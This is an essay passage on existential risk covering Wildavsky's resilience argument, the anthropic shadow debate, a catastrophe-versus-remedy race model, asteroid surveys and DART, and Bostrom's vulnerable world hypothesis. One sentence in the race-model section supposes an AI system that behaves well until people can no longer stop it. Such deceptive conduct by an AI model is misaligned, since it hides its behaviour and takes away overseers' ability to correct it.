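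The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people usually do better to rely on trial and error. He had published an article claiming that trying to remove all risk is itself dangerous, and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 seemed to refute it. Four days later, he defended the claim in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), a letter to *American Scientist*. The first models of any machine are unreliable, he argued, and people find the faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Requiring a guarantee of safety before trying anything would have stopped the steam engine.

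He called predicting and preventing harm "anticipation" and dealing with trouble after it occurs "resilience". Anticipation is expensive because people can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen. A society that guards against all of them has less money left for those it did not imagine. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts one of his examples of how money helps a society survive a disaster. The Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one the next year killed thousands in Managua, the capital of much poorer Nicaragua.

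Resilience of this kind works only if enough people and institutions survive the error, they have time to work out what went wrong before it happens again, and the next case is similar enough for the lesson to apply. Earthquakes meet all three conditions. A sudden extinction doesn't meet the first, since nobody survives it. A disaster that left scattered survivors could also fall short because, as *Carrying the Fire* points out, Wildavsky took for granted the markets and institutions that pass lessons on.

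Wildavsky accepted much of this. His letter recommends guarding in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they come. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had already written that if the slightest error could cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky's 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, still held that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. So he and Bostrom disagree less about how to handle unsurvivable dangers than about how many there are. People who argue about AI differ in much the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will develop much as earlier technologies did, and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

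Wildavsky's complaint about cost applies even to extinction. Suppose people can imagine 1,000 ways for the world to end, ten of these are real, and they have money to guard against twenty. If they choose at random, they will probably miss all ten. If evidence narrows the list to forty that include the real ones, they can expect to cover five and still be exposed to the other five. Anticipation is therefore limited by the quality of the evidence used to rank the dangers.

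Bostrom's argument is also compatible with planning from evidence. Nobody can learn from an extinction, but people can learn from smaller accidents, near misses, and laboratory tests of single parts. It is hard to know, though, whether the small version behaves like the large one. A small asteroid follows the same laws of motion as a big one, but people may learn little from a slow-spreading virus about one designed to spread fast.

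### What survivors can infer from surviving

People sometimes argue that humanity will probably survive the next danger because it has survived every one so far. Only survivors can make this argument, and researchers disagree about whether that weakens it.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the world has a 50 percent chance of surviving each century and that it has a 99 percent chance. A century passes and the world survives. The ordinary method, Bayes' rule, multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to what happened:

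- dangerous world: 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25
- safe world: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

The dangerous world's share of the total is 0.25 / 0.745, or about 34 percent. It falls to 20 percent after two centuries and to about 0.1 percent after ten.

Someone might object that this person was bound to find that the world had survived, since otherwise she would not have been there to look. If she was certain to observe survival, it can't count as evidence, and the probability of the dangerous world stays at 50 percent however many centuries pass.

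*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the best-known argument along these lines. An anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that nobody can observe because the events in it would have prevented observers from existing. In the paper's simplest example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it.

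If 1,000 planets were in this position, the volcano would erupt on 500 of them, and people would survive on only 50 of those. That would leave 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or about 9 percent, would have any trace of an eruption. A geologist who took 9 percent as the true risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5, since the true risk is 50 percent. The error grows as eruptions become deadlier, and for events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

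They apply this to dangers whose frequency people estimate mainly from the geological record, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. The chance that a passing star will throw the Earth out of its orbit is much less affected, because astronomers can estimate it by counting stars. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which uses the same model, adds that humans would not exist if the impact linked to the end of the dinosaurs had been much larger or smaller.

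The argument has also come up in a dispute about whether a particle collider might set off a change in the vacuum of space that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that cosmic rays with far more energy had been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without causing such a change. Ćirković and colleagues say this record shouldn't reassure anyone, because if the change had happened, no one would have been here to observe it.

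Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided the problem by using the time at which the Earth formed. If events that destroy planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since fewer of the later ones would last until intelligent life appeared. From the Earth's fairly late formation and the estimated ages of other planets, they calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

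In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that there is no bias to correct. He agrees that survivors will find traces of too few eruptions. But their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel. The table compares 1,000 planets where eruptions are common with 1,000 where they are rare. People survive one eruption in ten in both groups.

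| | 50% chance of eruption | 10% chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

People who find no trace of an eruption live on one of the 500 planets or one of the 900, so they should put the chance that eruptions are common at 500 in 1,400, or 36 percent. Someone should reach the same figure after getting tails from a coin that lands heads either 50 or 10 percent of the time. For people who find a trace, the figure is 50 in 60, the same as for a coin that lands heads. Making eruptions deadlier changes neither answer, because it moves planets between the last two rows in equal proportion.

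Thomas thinks a misleading comparison has made the anthropic shadow seem plausible. A woman who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes catches only long fish, so she can't learn from her catch how many small ones there are. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our existence is more like the second case, because people are more likely to be alive in a world where catastrophes are rare.

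In a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a commenter, Trammell, worked through an example with the same two risks. The two leading rules for reasoning from one's own existence both gave 36 percent. To stay at 50 percent, he wrote, a person would need a rule that first fixes the date and then treats her as equally likely to be alive on that date in either world. He knew of nobody who defends such a rule. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that if there are several inhabited planets, one of the two rules gives a slightly higher figure, 38.5 percent in his example. Finnveden still doubted that any large shadow exists.

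Thomas seems to be right, so 34 percent is a better answer than 50 percent. This is good news about natural dangers, because people have survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about one in 500 million.

The dispute matters much less for dangers that people have created, because the record of them is short whichever side is right. If a technology had a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year, the world would have a 45 percent chance of surviving the first eighty years. If the annual risk were 0.1 percent, that chance would be 92 percent. Eighty years without a catastrophe therefore only about double the odds that the risk is the lower of the two, and many of the technologies that worry people today are less than eighty years old or do not exist yet.

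### A race between catastrophe and remedy

A simple model can show how planned work and luck combine when the first catastrophe is final. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that each year there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 2 percent chance that an unplanned development removes the danger for good. Years in which neither happens don't affect which is likely to come first. The catastrophe is half as likely as the development, so the world ends with probability 1/3.

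If catastrophe arrives at rate *c* and remedies at rate *r*, catastrophe comes first with probability *c* / (*c* + *r*). If *c* is 1 percent and planned work raises *r* from 2 to 5 percent, the probability falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

The model assumes that the rates are constant and that the two events are independent. It also assumes that a remedy works completely and permanently, and that planned work doesn't bring the catastrophe nearer. The table relaxes some of these assumptions.

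| Catastrophe, per year | Unplanned remedy, per year | Planned remedy, per year | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | none | 33% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 3%, starting after 20 years | 24% |
| 2%, because the work speeds up the danger | 2% | 3% | 29% |
| 1% | none | 3% | 25% |
| 1% | none | none | 100%, eventually |

A twenty-year delay loses almost half of the planned work's potential gain. If the work doubles the danger while people look for a cure, it loses most of that gain, which was Muehlhauser's worry about growth.

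The model also shows why it is hard to learn about extinction from a list of successes. Historians in the surviving worlds would count three planned remedies for every two unplanned ones. They would find that ratio whether the annual chance of catastrophe had been 1 percent or 10 percent, although at 10 percent two-thirds of the worlds would have ended. Even if they could measure exactly what share of past rescues was planned, they could not infer from it how high the risk had been.

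The 2 percent for unplanned remedies needs a justification too. In Julian Simon's account, people look for substitutes because prices rise. In other cases a smaller disaster frightened them into looking. Natural epidemics, small asteroids and false nuclear alarms all produce signals of this kind. Other dangers would produce none until it was too late:

- a disease that somebody designs in secret and releases everywhere at once
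- a mirror bacterium, if the first one to escape can already spread
- a physics experiment that destroys the Earth
- a weapon that depends on a discovery nobody has made

AI is harder to classify because it has already caused visible incidents, but a system that behaved well until people could no longer stop it would give them no reason to search for a remedy. Remedies can still turn up without a search, as the drinks company's refrigerator did for the hypothetical vaccine, but probably less often. For dangers on the list, a cautious planner should use the lower rows of the table.

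### Asteroids

The clearest success of institutions against an extinction-level danger is the search for asteroids. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as large as the Earth. That month a committee of the US House of Representatives told NASA to plan a survey of large objects that might hit us. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough that an impact could damage the whole world.

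NASA reached the goal a few years late, and astronomers have now found more than 95 percent of the large asteroids. They can estimate this share by checking how many of the large asteroids spotted by a new telescope are already in the catalogue. If 95 out of 100 are, the catalogue is probably about 95 percent complete.

None of the large asteroids found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. According to figures in Ord's *The Precipice*, an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits in about one century in 6,000. The chance for the coming century is only about one in 120,000, because about one in twenty of these asteroids remains unfound.

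Astronomers achieved that reduction by cataloguing asteroids, without deflecting any. Their survey was a planned response, but it was luck that the asteroids it found were already on course to miss Earth. The survey reduced the risk in the sense Bostrom uses, in which risk depends on what people know. That knowledge would have been worth much more if an asteroid had been on course to hit, because it would have given people decades to prepare.

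People have also tested a way to use the time. On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that circled a larger one in just under twelve hours. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds in that time as a success. The crash shortened it by about half an hour, partly because the debris flying backwards gave the asteroid an extra push.

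Changing the orbit of Dimorphos does not show that anyone could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity, because an asteroid a kilometre across has roughly 250 to 300 times the mass of Dimorphos. But a small push can be enough if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 315 kilometres in a year, so by this simple calculation it takes about twenty years to move it by the radius of the Earth.

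In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that could have devastated a city but not the world. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) says the asteroid led the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first threat communication. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) reports that the chance of it hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 reached 3.1 percent before astronomers ruled out an impact in February 2025.

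A working asteroid search usually produces impact chances that rise and then fall to zero, which can look like false alarms. Suppose the first observations show that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earth diameters long, with the Earth on it. The chance of a hit is then about 1 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth diameters and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent. As the line gets shorter still, it will probably stop including the Earth, and the chance will drop to zero.

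The asteroid still had about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule out an impact. According to Scientific American, the telescope was designed to look at distant galaxies and ancient black holes. Even this carefully planned programme used equipment that governments had paid for out of curiosity.

Defences against asteroids and comets still have gaps. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers have still found fewer than half. Comets from the far edge of the solar system can arrive with about a year of warning, which is too little time to deflect them with a gentle push.

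Asteroids were also an unusually easy danger to plan for. They follow orbits that astronomers can calculate decades ahead, they don't react to what people do, and small ones arrive often enough to keep governments interested. The risk was already low, too. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) reproduces Ord's estimates of the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century.

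| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Giant volcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| AI that people fail to control | 1 in 10 |

The figures for man-made dangers are one philosopher's judgment and aren't based on a long record. If they are even roughly right, institutions have done best against one of the smallest dangers in the table.

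### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning helpful, or grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot un-invent a technology once they have it.

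His main example is an atomic bomb that is easier to make. Real ones take rare material and large factories, which is why only governments have made them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy isn't the obstacle. If physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone could make a bomb from common materials, some people would surely have used one. Nobody could have known beforehand that making a bomb would be hard.

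Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition now. Governments cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop a small group from doing something nearly everyone condemns. No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. And among billions of people, a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

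Nielsen invents a planet to show how a black ball might stay hidden. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen anything burn, and the danger would have sounded absurd until somebody understood the chemistry. One day a chemist learns to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark. Burning magnesium can take the oxygen it needs out of carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the sands and consumes everything in its path.

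He also explains why we can learn little about this kind of danger from a long safe past. The number of possible arrangements of molecules is so large that almost none have formed by chance in the past few billion years. A simple one that could ruin the Earth may therefore be possible even though it has never formed, and a designer who understands the chemistry can go directly to the dangerous ones. This makes the 2,000 centuries weak evidence about inventions, although they are strong evidence about volcanoes.

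If Bostrom were right, a world safe from black balls would need very thorough surveillance and some form of global government. The main objection, made in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, is that these carry catastrophic risks of their own. A global tyranny that could see everything might last for ever, which would also be an existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself and presents his argument as one reason for such powers, to be weighed against others. The essay's author accepted this.

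Nobody has the numbers needed to weigh these two risks. If surveillance cut the risk from black balls from 10 percent to 2 percent and added a 5 percent risk of permanent tyranny, the world would be slightly safer. If it added a 10 percent risk of tyranny, the world would be worse off. The objection doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the danger could be real even if the proposed remedy is terrible. Nielsen regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

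The hypothesis also covers catastrophes short of extinction. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of the world's people as devastation, and that would leave more than six billion survivors. Wildavsky's resilience could therefore still work after some black balls, though a huge number of people would have died.

Bostrom's milder proposal, which doesn't require watching everyone, is to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that the defences are ready first. In the race model, this would lower the rate of catastrophe and raise the rate of remedies. Nielsen notes that nobody has worked out how to make this profitable, since companies earn little from safety that everyone shares.

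### Dangers nobody has thought of

In Ord's table, the dangers people discovered most recently tend to look the worst. Dickens extends the pattern. Natural dangers seem small, those that appeared in the twentieth century larger, and those that future technology may bring largest. In a hundred years people may know of worse ones. There may also be dangers that are already possible but unnoticed. Governments had nuclear weapons for almost forty years before scientists realised, in the early 1980s, that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter.

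Dickens was no more than 50 percent confident in this argument. The strongest reply he discusses is that new dangers look worse because people know less about them. Someone who had just learned that asteroids exist, but not how often they hit, might reasonably have been terrified. Estimates of the risk fell as evidence accumulated, and the same could happen with engineered diseases or AI. Dickens wasn't persuaded, because earlier centuries lacked today's technology. His reason seems fair for AI and engineered diseases, but it doesn't establish that the trend will continue with dangers nobody can identify.

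A commenter, Stefan Schubert, raised another doubt. Ord's categories are broad, so a future surprise may well be a new kind of engineered disease or a new way for AI to go wrong. People preparing for the category would then already have done some useful work.

The few published estimates of the risk from unforeseen dangers differ widely. Ord gives unforeseen human-made dangers a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" 1 in 1,000 in 2015. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids they have missed because the missing ones resemble those in the catalogue and because they can check one telescope's results against another's. There is no second, independent list of future inventions that would allow a similar check.

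Dickens concludes only weakly that unknown risks favour broad efforts. No one can make a targeted plan against a danger they haven't thought of, but known dangers are easier to work on and already receive little money. Broad efforts would also have to work before the harm was done. Hospitals help only after people fall ill, and if a disease could kill everyone, they might be overwhelmed within weeks. A laboratory that routinely tests sewage for unfamiliar genetic material might detect an infection nobody had imagined while there was still time to contain it.
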